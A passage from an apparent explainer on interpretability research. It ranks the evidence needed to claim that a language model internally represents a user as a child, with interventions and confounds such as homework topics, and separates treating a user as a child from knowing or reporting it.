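| 4. Replaceable | A reconstruction that includes this feature can stand in for the activations | Swap it in during chats with children and with adults, and check that the replies stay the same |
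| 5. Used | The feature makes the model treat the user as a child | Keep the text fixed, raise or remove the feature, and compare the replies with those after equally large changes in other directions. Then block the proposed route and see whether the effect disappears |
| 6. Explanatory | The model combines certain clues into this feature, which then simplifies its wording and makes it more cautious | Predict the results of new interventions in advance, for example that cutting one connection removes the caution but leaves the simple wording |

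Level 1 is very easy to reach because the model computes its activations from the text. If the text indicates the user's age, the activations will probably contain some of that information.

Level 3 depends heavily on the data. If all the children in the sample write about homework and none of the adults do, a direction for "homework" fits as well as one for "child". The sample therefore needs teachers who discuss homework and children who discuss something else. The same confusion can affect level 5, because raising a homework feature might also make the wording simpler. Raising the homework feature on its own would help show whether the replies change in the same way.

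The original sentence can be false even if all six claims are true. An adult who writes short messages about cartoons might activate the feature, and the model would then treat them as a child. For the model to *know* that a user is a child, the user must also be a child, and the feature must be right too often for luck to explain it. If "knows" includes being able to say so, the researchers must also ask the model. It might say that it can't tell the user's age but still explain everything in simpler words. "The model treats the user as a child but doesn't report it" would describe that case accurately and is hardly longer than the company's sentence.
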